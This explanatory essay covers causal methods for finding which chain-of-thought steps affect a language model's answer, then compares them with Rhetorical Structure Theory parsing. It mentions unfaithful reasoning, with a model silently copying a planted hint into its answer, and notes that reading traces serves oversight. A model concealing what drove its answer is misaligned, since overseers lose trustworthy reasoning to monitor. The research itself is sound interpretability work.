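# Finding the load-bearing steps in a language model's chain of thought

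## What it means for a reasoning step to be load-bearing

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Models often write one when asked to think step by step, and developers now train reasoning models, which write a long one before answering. Like a student's rough working, the text contains restatements of the problem, recalled formulas, sums, second thoughts and checks. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied twenty traces from a mid-sized reasoning model working on hard mathematics questions, which averaged 144 sentences each.

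A step in a chain of thought is load-bearing if its presence or content affects the answer. Engineers who want shorter traces would like to know which steps these are, and so would anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. But "affects the answer" can mean several things, and in real traces a step can be load-bearing in one sense and not in another.

### Why one question has many traces

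A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. This process generates both the reasoning and the final answer.

Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different traces. An early draw that starts a sentence about the price per pen, where another run starts one about the price per pack, sends everything after it down a different route. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) describes the result as a tree, with the question at the root and an answer at the end of each branch. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, express the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ as a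 total over all possible traces, which for discrete text amounts to

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_n} P(a \mid s_1,\dots,s_n, q)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, q).$$

The product is the probability that the model writes that particular series of steps, and the factor in front is the probability of the answer given those steps. There are too many possible traces to compute the sum, so researchers sample traces instead.

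A model can solve the same problem on some runs and fail on others. To find their questions, Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and kept ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. You can learn little from a single right or wrong trace on those questions. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a single sample is inadequate for understanding causal influence, and that the practical remedy is to fix the trace up to some point and resample only what follows. Each continuation, run to a final answer, is called a rollout. A step's effect is then how it changes the probabilities of the final answers across rollouts.

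### The pens trace

Here is an invented example, small enough to keep in one's head. Pens cost £2 for 3, and orders over 10 pens get 10% off. What do 12 pens cost? A model writes:

1. I need the price of 12 pens.
2. 12 pens make 4 groups of 3.
3. At £2 a group, that is £8.
4. Wait, I should check whether the discount applies.
5. 12 is more than 10, so it does.
6. 10% off £8 is £7.20.
7. The answer is £7.20.

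A reader would naturally take step 4 as the decisive one, since the trace has reached £8 by then and could easily have stopped. Steps 1 and 7 seem to contribute little to the answer. But these are judgements about the text, and the model may not have depended on the text in the way a reader would.

### Correct, relevant, faithful

Step 2 is correct because 12 divided by 3 is 4, which anyone can check without running the model. To find out whether step 2 is causally relevant, we need an experiment in which we change "4 groups" to "5 groups", let the model continue, and see whether it still answers £7.20. Barez, Wu and colleagues describe this as a negation test in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. If you can negate an assertion without changing the answer, the assertion was irrelevant.

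On sums this easy, a written step may well be decorative. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that the model Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, corrupted one step, cut the trace off there and had the model continue. Only 3.9% of continuations followed the error to a wrong answer on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems much like the pens question, compared with 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of corruption differed between the two sets, which makes the comparison less reliable, but with numerical edits alone the share still reached 64.5% on the harder set's multi-step arithmetic.

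Reaching the right answer after a corrupted step doesn't prove that the model ignored the step, since it may have read the error and repaired it. Jia and Mu used a second language model as a judge to distinguish these cases, and it classed 94.5% of the GSM8K continuations as silently bypassing the error. But that figure is sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions. Across all their datasets, different wordings put the bypass share anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% of the continuations that did not follow the error. The count of errors that propagated remained stable, so it is the more reliable measure.

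Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A model may write that the hypotenuse is 16, then use "the hypotenuse length of 13" in a later sentence and reach the correct perimeter, 30 cm. The answer did not depend on the incorrect 16, and the 13 came from something the model did not write down. Or suppose the prompt contains a planted hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. That step could be load-bearing, in that changing it changes the answer, but the trace would still not show where the figure came from.

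Showing that a chain of thought is causally relevant does not establish that it is faithful. Jia and Mu say explicitly that their test covers the link from the trace to the answer, not the link from the model's internal computation to the trace. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling a chain faithful only if it is sound, is causally relevant and discloses everything that mattered. By that definition, an accurate record of a mistaken calculation is unfaithful. That seems awkward, because someone debugging a model would want exactly that kind of record, so it is cleaner to leave correctness out of the definition.

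### Necessity and sufficiency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern account of causes to David Lewis, for whom a cause is "something that makes a difference" compared with what would have happened without it. Lawyers know this as the but-for test. Lewis also extended the idea to cases involving chance, where an outcome depends on an event if the outcome would have been much less likely without it. This version suits sampled text.

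A step is necessary, then, if the answer would not have come without it. It is sufficient if supplying it brings about the answer where the answer would otherwise have failed to appear. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give both ideas as probabilities. Write $x$ and $y$ for a cause and an outcome that occurred, $x'$ and $y'$ for their absence, and $y_x$ for "$y$ would occur if someone brought about $x$". The probabilities of necessity (PN), of sufficiency (PS) and of both together (PNS) are

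$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y'), \qquad PNS = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'}).$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in a case where the cause and outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. In epidemiology, this is the chance that a patient who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a healthy, unexposed person would have fallen ill if exposed. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

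Yu and colleagues carry these definitions over to reasoning. They apply sufficiency to a whole chain $S$:

$$PS(S, q) = P\big(A_{do(S)} = y \mid A \neq y,\ \bar S,\ q\big).$$

Here $A$ is the model's answer, $y$ the correct one, $\bar S$ some other chain that led to a wrong answer, and $do(S)$ the act of putting $S$ in its place. Necessity applies to a single step $s_t$:

$$PN(S, \bar s_t, q) = P\big(A_{do(s_{<t},\, \bar s_t,\, s'_{>t})} \neq y \mid A = y,\ S,\ q\big).$$

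The test keeps everything before the step, replaces the step with a corrupted version $\bar s_t$, has the model write all the later steps afresh, and measures how often the correct answer is lost. The joint quantity, PNS, is the probability that the original chain gives $y$ and the altered chain does not. The mathematics doesn't require $y$ to be the correct answer. For finding load-bearing steps, it makes more sense to use whatever answer the trace reached, because a wrong answer can depend on a step too.

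These statements describe one trace under two incompatible conditions, so nobody can observe them directly. Two assumptions make them measurable. Exogeneity means that each step depends only on the question and the steps before it, which is close to true of a language model by construction. Monotonicity means that swapping in an incorrect step never rescues a trace that would otherwise have failed. Under both assumptions, PNS is the probability of the correct answer with the original chain minus its probability with the altered one. Monotonicity is the less secure assumption, because a glaring mistake could prompt the model to check its work and also catch an earlier error. Yu and colleagues show that monotonicity is unnecessary when the original chain always yields the correct answer. PNS is then one minus the probability that the altered chain also yields it.

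Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of 100 rollouts end at £7.20 and 10 at £8 when step 4 of the pens trace is in place. When "That settles the price" replaces it, 30 end at £7.20 and 70 at £8. Taking the presence of step 4 as the cause and granting both assumptions, PNS is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Tian and Pearl's formulas divide that difference by 0.9 to get PN, about 0.67, and by 0.7 to get PS, about 0.86. Step 4 is closer to sufficient than to necessary, because adding it would correct most of the rollouts that fail without it, while about a third of the rollouts that succeed with it would have succeeded anyway.

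Yu and colleagues tested how many steps are unnecessary in practice by removing those that scored below a threshold. For Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct on GSM8K, the average chain shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the average chain shrank only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The gain in accuracy deserves little weight because the pruning procedure takes the correct answer as an input, but the difference in how much the chains shrank fits what Jia and Mu found about easy and hard tasks.

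A chain-level notion of sufficiency cannot single out a step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, offer a step-level one. They compare the model's confidence in its own final answer with a step intact and with the numbers in that step slightly altered, and they do so twice. Leaving the earlier steps as they were gives a measure of necessity, $ATE_{nec}$ (ATE stands for average treatment effect, the change in outcome that an intervention produces). Altering the numbers in all the earlier steps as well gives a measure of sufficiency, $ATE_{suf}$, because the step now has to pull the model towards the answer with little help. Their True-Thinking Score averages the two sizes:

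$$TTS(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|ATE_{nec}| + |ATE_{suf}|\big).$$

Step 6 of the pens trace shows why one measure is not enough. A model that can take 10% off £8 unaided doesn't need "10% off £8 is £7.20", so the step may look unnecessary while steps 1 to 5 are intact. If those steps are garbled, step 6 still holds everything the answer requires. Zhao and colleagues found that the two measures often disagreed about the same step. They also found that many steps scored close to zero on the average of the two. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, about 35% of steps from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less.

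Those shares probably overstate how much of a trace is decoration. The score comes from forcing the model to answer immediately after the step, and Bogdan and colleagues point out that this undervalues early steps when the calculation they lead to hasn't appeared yet. Step 4 of the pens trace is an example.

### Putting a number on the shift

With only £7.20 and £8 in play, a difference of two percentages does the job. Real traces scatter over many answers, and it helps to have one number for how far the whole distribution moved. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

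$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Let $P$ be the distribution without step 4 (0.3 for £7.20, 0.7 for £8) and $Q$ the distribution with it (0.9 and 0.1). The divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. If removing the step had only lowered the probability of £7.20 from 0.9 to 0.85, the divergence would have been about 0.012. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

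The divergence depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$, and swapping them changes the first figure to 0.79. If $Q$ gives zero probability to an answer that $P$ allows, the divergence is infinite, which is a nuisance when both distributions are estimated from a hundred samples. The divergence also doesn't show whether the shift was towards the right answer or away from it. Bogdan and colleagues use it to measure counterfactual importance, which is how much the answers shift when a resampled step with a different meaning replaces the original.

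### Direct and total effect

Step 4 contains no number or result, so if it makes the answer £7.20, it does so by causing steps 5 and 6. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) separates the total effect of a cause, through every route, from its direct effect, with everything in between held fixed. The standard example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes clots, so the total effect could be small or even favourable while the direct effect is harmful.

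We can measure the total effect of step 4 by replacing it and letting the model write the rest. To measure the direct effect, we replace it but keep steps 5 to 7 word for word. In this second test, the answer will almost certainly still be £7.20, so step 4 will appear to do nothing. Both results are right because the tests measure different effects.

To hold the intermediate steps fixed, an experimenter has to choose their values. Pearl calls the effect controlled if the experimenter picks the values, and natural if the intermediates take the values they would have had without the cause. In medicine the natural effect is hard to estimate, because it would mean observing the same patient both treated and untreated. A language model, however, can be rerun from the same sentence as often as needed. But joining a sentence to the steps that would have appeared without it might produce "Wait, I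 should check whether the discount applies. The answer is £8." This is an off-policy edit, text the model would hardly ever write itself, and the model's response to it may not reveal much about how it ordinarily reasons.

Step 5 raises a different difficulty. Once step 4 is written, some version of "12 is more than 10" is almost certain to follow, so if you delete step 5 and resample, the model will usually write it again. Bogdan and colleagues describe such computations as necessary for the answer but predetermined. Step 5 therefore has almost no effect under resampling, although it is hard to imagine a trace reaching £7.20 without establishing that the discount applies. Whether step 5 counts as load-bearing depends on whether you are looking for content the answer needs or for the point where the outcome could still have changed.

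### Redundancy

Suppose the model had added this sentence after step 6: "Another way: over 10 pens the discount brings each pen down to 60p, and 12 times 60p is £7.20." The trace would then contain two complete derivations that share no step. The model would still reach £7.20 from the new sentence if step 3, 4 or 6 were deleted, and from the old steps if the new sentence were deleted. Steps 1 and 7 were already dispensable. Every step would therefore have a probability of necessity near zero, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would have to report that nothing in the trace supports the answer.

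Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses the same structure using a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needs both, each passes the but-for test. If either would have been enough, neither passes, because removing only one would not prevent the fire. Under Halpern's modified definition, the pair is then the cause and each member is part of a cause. Under the earlier definitions it revises, each is a cause outright, because the fire would depend on it if the other were absent.

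That second approach can also be run as an experiment by removing the second derivation before testing step 6. But it is hard to know which sentences to remove. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, so testing every pair with 100 rollouts each would take over a million rollouts, and testing every group of three would take even more.

Some backups don't appear in the original trace because the model never had to use them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins take aim, and the second holds fire on seeing the first shoot. If the first had not shot, the second would have killed the victim. A model can behave similarly. The question is still in the prompt, so when an experimenter removes step 6, the model may write it again a line later, as Macar and colleagues point out, or it may work out the discount without writing anything.

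### Two ways of looking for the steps that matter

One strategy is to infer the structure of the reasoning from the text. Step 4 opens with "Wait" and challenges the earlier steps, step 5 responds to that challenge, and step 6 draws on steps 3 and 5. Linguists have formal schemes for describing these rhetorical relations, and a program can apply them in a single pass over the trace. In the redundant version, a parse would also show that two separate lines of argument reach £7.20, which deleting one step at a time misses.

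A parse cannot show that without step 4, 70 rollouts in 100 would have stopped at £8. Finding that out requires the other strategy, intervening on the trace and measuring what changes. Intervention takes a lot of compute. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of average length in the *Thought Anchors* study would need about 14,400 rollouts.

Different interventions can also give different results for the same step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave a small model chains of made-up facts to look up. Editing a stated step in the text switched the answer to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. Activation patching, which leaves the text alone and replaces the model's internal values at that step with values from another run, did so in 76.9%. In an item-by-item comparison, 111 steps counted as load-bearing only under text editing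 and 14 only under patching. Because the result depends on the test, any claim that a step is load-bearing should name the test used.

Still, an intervention measures something about the model, which parsing the text does not. If the steps that look central in the text were reliably the ones that shift the answer, a parse could replace thousands of rollouts. But models learned to write from human explanations, so they could reproduce the structure of an argument without relying on it. Whether discourse structure can replace interventions is therefore an empirical question.

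## Parsing a trace with Rhetorical Structure Theory

Most programs that parse the structure of whole documents use Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST). According to the RST site's *Introduction to RST*, a team at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute was trying to make a computer write text in about 1983. They could find no account of discourse detailed enough to guide such a program, so they developed RST from edited and carefully prepared texts. In *Rhetorical Structure Theory and Text Analysis*, Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson (1989) report analysing more than 400 such texts, including recipes, travel brochures, memos and letters to the editor.

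A chain of thought contains claims, support, questions and conclusions, which are the things Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) describes.

### Units, nuclei and satellites

An analyst first cuts the text into units, which later writers call elementary discourse units. Mann and colleagues use roughly one unit per clause, but they keep a clause with the rest of its sentence if it is a subject or object, or if it is a restrictive relative clause like "that I bought" in "the pens that I bought". This rule divides the seven steps of the pens trace into eight units. Step 4 stays whole because "whether the discount applies" is the object of "check". Step 5 splits into "12 is more than 10" (5a) and "so it does" (5b).

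The analyst then links neighbouring spans of text. Usually one span, the nucleus, is more central to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports it. Stede, in *RST Revisited*, counts 21 such relations among the 24 in the theory's best-known version. The other three (Sequence, Contrast and Joint) link equally central spans, so each span is a nucleus.

Each relation's definition names the effect that the writer plausibly wanted to have on a reader. Here is Evidence in full, lightly reworded from Mann and colleagues:

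- Constraint on the nucleus: the reader might not believe it as firmly as the writer would like.
- Constraint on the satellite: the reader believes it already, or will find it credible.
- Constraint on the two together: understanding the satellite makes the reader believe the nucleus more.
- Effect: the reader's belief in the nucleus increases.
- Locus of effect: the nucleus.

Their example is a letter to a computer magazine. The writer claims that a published tax program works, then adds that its result matched a hand calculation to the penny. The claim is the nucleus and the matching result is the satellite. In the pens trace, 5a is likewise evidence for 5b.

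With Evidence, the locus of effect is the nucleus alone, and the satellite "supports the nucleus, but does not contribute to it", as Mann and colleagues put it. In a relation like Circumstance, the satellite gives the situation in which to interpret the nucleus. The reader is meant to see how the two fit together, so the locus of effect includes both.

Linked spans form larger spans, which the analyst links in turn until one tree covers the text. A relation joins only adjacent spans, and each span has only one parent. The whole analysis depends on judgement. The analyst cannot ask the writer, so each label means that the writer plausibly intended the effect associated with that relation. Mann and colleagues consider it normal for analysts to draw different trees for the same text.

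Analysts use a deletion test to tell nuclei from satellites. If you cut the satellites from a text, the rest still conveys the gist, whereas cutting the nuclei leaves an incoherent series of remarks. Mann and colleagues developed this test into a pruning procedure that works down from the top of the tree and removes each satellite whose relation has its effect on the nucleus alone. When they pruned their analysis of a lobby group's two-page fundraising letter, only the sentence requesting a special contribution remained.

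This resembles the deletion experiments that researchers run on chains of thought, but it shows only whether a person could still follow the shortened text, not what the writer would have concluded without the missing sentence.

### A tree for the pens trace

Here is one possible analysis of the pens trace, with N for nucleus and S for satellite.

```
Solutionhood
├─ S: 1   I need the price of 12 pens.
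└─ N: Evidence
   ├─ S: Background
   │  ├─ S: Evidence
   │  │  ├─ S: 2   12 pens make 4 groups of 3.
   │  │  └─ N: 3   At £2 a group, that is £8.
   │  └─ N: Justify
   │     ├─ S: Solutionhood
   │     │  ├─ S: 4   Wait, I should check whether the discount applies.
   │     │  └─ N: Evidence
   │     │     ├─ S: 5a  12 is more than 10,
   │     │     └─ N: 5b  so it does.
   │     └─ N: 6   10% off £8 is £7.20.
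   └─ N: 7   The answer is £7.20.
```

Solutionhood links a question or need (the satellite) to whatever meets it (the nucleus). It appears twice, once for the whole problem and once for the question about the discount. Background marks text that helps the reader understand the nucleus. For example, the £8 in step 3 helps the reader understand step 6. Justify marks text that gives the writer the right to say something. In this trace, the model is entitled to take 10% off because the discount applies.

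Pruning this tree leaves a good summary with none of the working: "I need the price of 12 pens. The answer is £7.20." Step 1 survives because the Solutionhood relation has its effect on both parts.

### Marcu's importance score

Pruning only sorts units into those that stay and those that go. Marcu (1997), in *The Rhetorical Parsing, Summarization, and Generation of Natural Language Texts*, ranks them. Every node in the tree gets a promotion set, which contains the units that best represent it. A single unit represents itself. A larger span inherits the promotion set of its nucleus, or of all its nuclei if it has more than one. A unit therefore climbs the tree as long as it is on the nucleus side of each relation, and stops when it reaches the satellite side of one. Its score depends on how high it climbs:

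$$
\text{score}(u, D, d) = \begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } D \text{ is empty} \\
d & \text{if } u \in \text{promotion}(D) \\
d - 1 & \text{if } u \in \text{parentheticals}(D) \\
\max\big(\text{score}(u, D_L, d-1),\ \text{score}(u, D_R, d-1)\big) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $u$ is the unit, $D$ is the tree, and $D_L$ and $D_R$ are its left and right branches. The value $d$ starts at the number of levels in the tree and drops by one at each level down. The third line handles asides in brackets or dashes, which the pens trace doesn't have.

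Marcu's running example is a short passage about the weather on Mars, whose tree has six levels. "Mars experiences frigid weather conditions" reaches the root and scores 6. The lowest score, 1, goes to "because of the low atmospheric pressure", the reason liquid water there would evaporate almost instantly. This ranking is sensible for writing a summary, since few people would want the air pressure in a one-line account of Martian weather, but it places a cause below two parenthetical asides.

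The pens tree has seven levels. Step 7 is on the nucleus side at every level, so it represents the root and scores 7. Step 6 is on the nucleus side in the Justify and Background relations, but the span from step 2 to step 6 is a satellite of step 7. The highest node step 6 represents is therefore two levels below the root, which gives it a score of 5. Step 4 is a satellite in its first relation, so it stays five levels below the root and scores 2.

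Another analyst might read steps 2 to 6 as an account of what the model did next, and not as an argument for £7.20. On that reading, the first calculation, the check and the second calculation form a Sequence of equals, and step 5 is an Elaboration that adds detail to step 4. The scores for both readings are:

| Unit | Read as an argument | Read as a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I need the price of 12 pens. | 6 | 6 |
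| 2. 12 pens make 4 groups of 3. | 3 | 3 |
| 3. At £2 a group, that is £8. | 4 | 5 |
| 4. Wait, I should check whether the discount applies. | 2 | 5 |
| 5a. 12 is more than 10, | 1 | 1 |
| 5b. so it does. | 3 | 2 |
| 6. 10% off £8 is £7.20. | 5 | 5 |
| 7. The answer is £7.20. | 7 | 7 |

Step 1 gets a 6 because it sits directly below the root, although it is never a nucleus. Stede describes a later version of Marcu's measure that avoids this by counting the satellite links between a unit and the root. On the argument reading, steps 1 and 6 then tie with one link each, and steps 2, 4 and 5a rank last with three each.

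### The case for nuclei as load-bearing steps

A reasonable hypothesis is that the nuclei are the load-bearing steps, so the units that rise highest in the tree are the ones whose removal would change the answer.

Nuclei match what human readers consider important. Marcu asked 13 graduate students to rate how much each unit in five *Scientific American* texts belonged in a summary, and asked two computational linguists to draw the trees. The students' ratings correlated with the nuclei. For instance, 12 of the 13 students gave the sentence about frigid weather the top rating. A program that used the importance score to write summaries picked 66% of the sentences that the students thought important, and 68% of its choices were right. Random selection scored about 38% on both measures, and the summariser in Microsoft Office 97 did hardly better.

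Language models learned to write from texts like these. When a sentence builds on earlier material, that material tends to be in a nucleus. For example, Stede cites a theory by Cristea and colleagues that expressions such as "it" refer back to nuclei more often than to satellites. Marcu also proposed that a relation between two long spans should hold between their nuclei too. If so, the nuclei alone would form a skeleton of the argument. In the pens trace, the skeleton includes £8 and £7.20, the two amounts that later steps reuse. Repetitions and digressions usually become satellites, and you would expect a model not to need them.

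If we set aside steps 1 and 7, which only state the question and the answer, the argument reading ranks step 6 first, then step 3, then steps 2 and 5b together, then step 4 and finally step 5a. This is a decent ranking of the content that the answer needs, but it is nearly the reverse of a ranking by where the outcome could still have changed. Step 4 comes second to last, even though most of the invented rollouts without it ended at £8.

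### Conclusions rise and support sinks

Step 4 is an example of a more general problem. In the Evidence relation, the claim is the nucleus and its support is the satellite, so when a model derives a result, the result sits higher in the tree than the derivation. A high score may therefore mark a conclusion rather than the steps that produced it.

This ordering makes sense for a writer who already believes the claim and wants to persuade somebody else. They could swap one piece of evidence for another without changing the purpose of the text, which Stede gives as one of the original reasons for ranking satellites below nuclei. But if a model is still working out the price and can't reach £7.20 without first writing down £8, the £8 is not optional support.

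A model can sometimes get the answer without the text, as Jia and Mu's results on grade-school problems suggest. Those traces may fit the picture of a writer defending a settled claim rather well. But a trace the model needed can contain exactly the same sentences as one it didn't need, and an analyst would draw the same tree for both.

Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because a nucleus can be either a cause or an effect. In RST's Cause relation the satellite gives the cause, and in its Result relation the satellite gives the effect. In the fundraising letter, Mann and colleagues make the overstretched staff the nucleus and the resulting need for help the satellite. The choice of nucleus shows which part the writer emphasises, not which part led to the other.

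The relation also doesn't depend on which part comes first. "The discount applies, because 12 is more than 10" contains the same Evidence relation as step 5, in reverse order. A language model writes from left to right, so in the reversed sentence the comparison cannot have led the model to write "the discount applies". *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which proposes an annotation scheme for reasoning traces, gives this as one reason existing schemes don't fit them. Organised texts often have parts that depend on later parts, but in a trace, as in improvised speech, each part can causally depend only on earlier ones.

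Rhetorical Structure Theory was created to describe texts "rather than the processes of creating or reading and understanding them", according to the RST site. Mann and colleagues also assume that every part of a coherent text contributes to a single purpose, and the analyst's task is to work out what each part contributes. This assumption is a problem for a chain of thought, where the question is whether each step contributed anything. An analyst can find a plausible role for a sentence that had no effect on the rest of the model's output.

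### What linguists mean by nuclearity

The hypothesis also assumes that "nucleus" has a single meaning, which linguists dispute. Trained students drew RST trees for 175 German newspaper commentaries, and Stede occasionally asked them why they had chosen one span over another as the nucleus. From their answers and some further observations, Stede lists ten different grounds for the choice. For example, a span might serve the overall aim of the text, later sentences might return to its topic, or it might be the main clause of its sentence. In some cases, the definition of the relation requires one part to be the nucleus.

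These grounds are largely independent and can conflict. In the pens trace, step 7 ("The answer is £7.20") is a nucleus if judged by how directly it serves the trace's purpose, but a satellite if judged by its repetition of step 6. An analyst who gives more weight to the repetition would label step 7 a Restatement of step 6. Step 6 would then rise to the root and score 7, and step 7 would drop to 5.

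Stede doubts that a single principle underlies all ten grounds, and objects that analysts have to choose a nucleus for almost every pair of spans, even where neither seems more important. The annotators of the RST Discourse Treebank, a standard collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, could avoid that choice for seventeen relations, which came in one version with a single nucleus and another with several. They used the single-nucleus versions 1,801 times and the versions with several 1,905 times. Other theories of text coherence, including Hobbs's and Kehler's, have no systematic equivalent of nuclearity.

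Stede thinks nuclearity explains a lot about argumentative text but much less about narrative or exposition. A reasoning trace is partly an argument for its answer and partly a record of what the model tried. Whether step 4 of the pens trace scores 2 or 5 depends on which way the analyst reads it, and the wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

### How accurate the parsers are

Even if analysts agreed on the right tree, a parser would still have to find it. Researchers score the parts of this task separately. Segmentation is finding where the units begin. The span score measures whether the parser groups units into the right larger spans, regardless of their labels. The nuclearity score requires the right span and nucleus, the relation score requires the right span and relation name, and the full score requires all three. All are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct items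 that the parser finds with the share of its output that is correct.

*Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) compared several kinds of parser on 38 test articles from the *Wall Street Journal* treebank and on GUM, a collection that covers sixteen spoken and written genres. *RAG-RST* (Sediqin and Argamon, 2026) also tested on 38 *Wall Street Journal* articles, but used more lenient scoring.

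| Parser | Text | Segmentation | Span | Nuclearity | Relation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gessler and Zeldes: Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | *Wall Street Journal* | 98.2 | 76.7 | 66.4 | 56.4 | 55.1 |
| Gessler and Zeldes: Ettin-400M, fine-tuned | GUM | 94.7 | 72.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| Gessler and Zeldes: DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | *Wall Street Journal* | 66.3 | 46.3 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 28.2 |
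| Sediqin and Argamon: LLaMA-3 with retrieved examples | *Wall Street Journal*, lenient scoring | not given | 89.2 | 79.1 | 71.1 | 67.4 |

Finding the units in newspaper text is close to a solved problem, but building the tree is not. The best parser trained by Gessler and Zeldes gets about two thirds on nuclearity, the score that matters most here, and the best full-tree parser on GUM gets a lower 58.4. Prompting a large model works badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, given worked examples but no training on the task, failed to produce a well-formed tree for 9 of the 38 articles.

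RAG-RST looks up 50 labelled examples that resemble the pair of spans in question and shows them to the model before it chooses a label. Its scores are much higher than the others but not comparable with them, because its scoring counts single units as spans, and a parser gets those right whenever its segmentation is right. Gessler and Zeldes leave them out. Sediqin and Argamon also list an earlier parser with a full score of 0.581, the same figure Gessler and Zeldes cite for it in a comparison with their own stricter scores. Part of the improvement Sediqin and Argamon report may therefore come from the scoring.

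Current reasoning models don't do well even when they are given the two spans to relate. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tested several of them on naming the relation between a given pair. On the RST collections, GPT-5-mini with high reasoning effort was right 46.6% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the best system trained for the task. Sediqin and Argamon offer a plausible explanation for this sort of gap, which is that a model can detect that one clause adds to another but hasn't learned the annotators' convention for where Elaboration ends and Background begins. If they are right, the labels partly record a convention, and it would be surprising if that convention matched the causes of a model's answer.

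Errors also do the most damage near the top of the tree, where parsers are weakest, because a wrong nucleus there changes which unit a whole branch sends upwards. In the tests by Gessler and Zeldes, all of the parsers trained on the newspaper articles found over 90% of the spans that contain two units, but the best figure for spans of 9 to 16 units was 58.7%. A mathematics trace can run to well over a hundred sentences, so the spans near the root of its tree would be far longer. In 1997, the importance scores from Marcu's parser had correlations of 0.480 and 0.449 with those from the two analysts' trees, compared with 0.798 between the analysts' scores. Today's parsers are presumably closer to the analysts on texts of that kind.

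Neither the *Wall Street Journal* treebank nor GUM contains reasoning traces, and it is hard to guess how much accuracy would drop on them. Parsers identify relations more accurately when a word such as "but" signals them, and traces are full of "so" and "wait". But most of the parsers did worse on speech than on writing, and traces have some of the disorder of speech.

### Checks and abandoned attempts

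Some parts of a trace have no obvious place in an RST tree. *ReasoningFlow* points out that verification, where the writer checks an earlier result, rarely appears in news or well-organised arguments, so the existing schemes do not cover it.

The RST relation that fits best depends on the result of the check. If the question had been about 9 pens, step 5 would have read "9 is less than 10, so it doesn't". Steps 4 and 5 would then confirm the price already reached, and an analyst could label them as Evidence for it, which makes them a satellite. With 12 pens, the check shows that £8 is not the final price. The earlier price now looks like the satellite, perhaps under Antithesis, where the satellite is an idea that the author rejects. But Antithesis doesn't quite fit, because the £8 is rejected only as the final price and step 6 still uses it.

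Step 4 has the same words in both cases. The analyst labels it after seeing how the trace ends, but when the model writes "Wait", the check could still confirm or overturn the earlier reasoning. The finished tree doesn't preserve that uncertainty, which matters to anyone looking for the point where the answer was decided.

Backtracking causes similar trouble on a larger scale. Suppose a model spends twenty sentences on an approach, abandons it and starts again. RST doesn't require the analyst to give those sentences a role, but without one they count as a non sequitur. They might become the satellite of an Antithesis attached near the root, and then the conclusion of the failed attempt would score higher than most of the successful one. That score may be deserved if the failure led the model to the right approach, but the tree would be the same if the model would have found that approach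 just as well without it.

RST's tree structure is another obstacle, because each span can have only one parent and can attach only to a neighbouring span. In the redundant version of the pens trace, an extra sentence after step 6 calculates £7.20 again from a price of 60p a pen. This sentence confirms step 6, supports step 7 and relies on step 5 for the discount, and a single parent link can't show all three relations. Attaching only to neighbours is a problem in long traces, where a check may refer to a result a hundred sentences earlier, with several unrelated calculations in between.

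Linguists have run into this limit with ordinary text as well. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory so that relations can cross and several can hold at once. This removes much of the difficulty with the form, but the labels still describe a writer's purposes, and models recognise them even less accurately. In Li and Carenini's tests, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on them was 36.0%. *ReasoningFlow* (2025), an earlier paper on the annotation scheme for traces, replaces the tree with a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops, in which a step can draw on any number of earlier steps.

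## Parsing a trace with a scheme made for reasoning

The scheme in *ReasoningFlow* represents a trace as a directed acyclic graph, so a step can link back to any number of earlier steps, however distant. Applying RST's ban on crossing links to these graphs would remove about 42.6% of the links.

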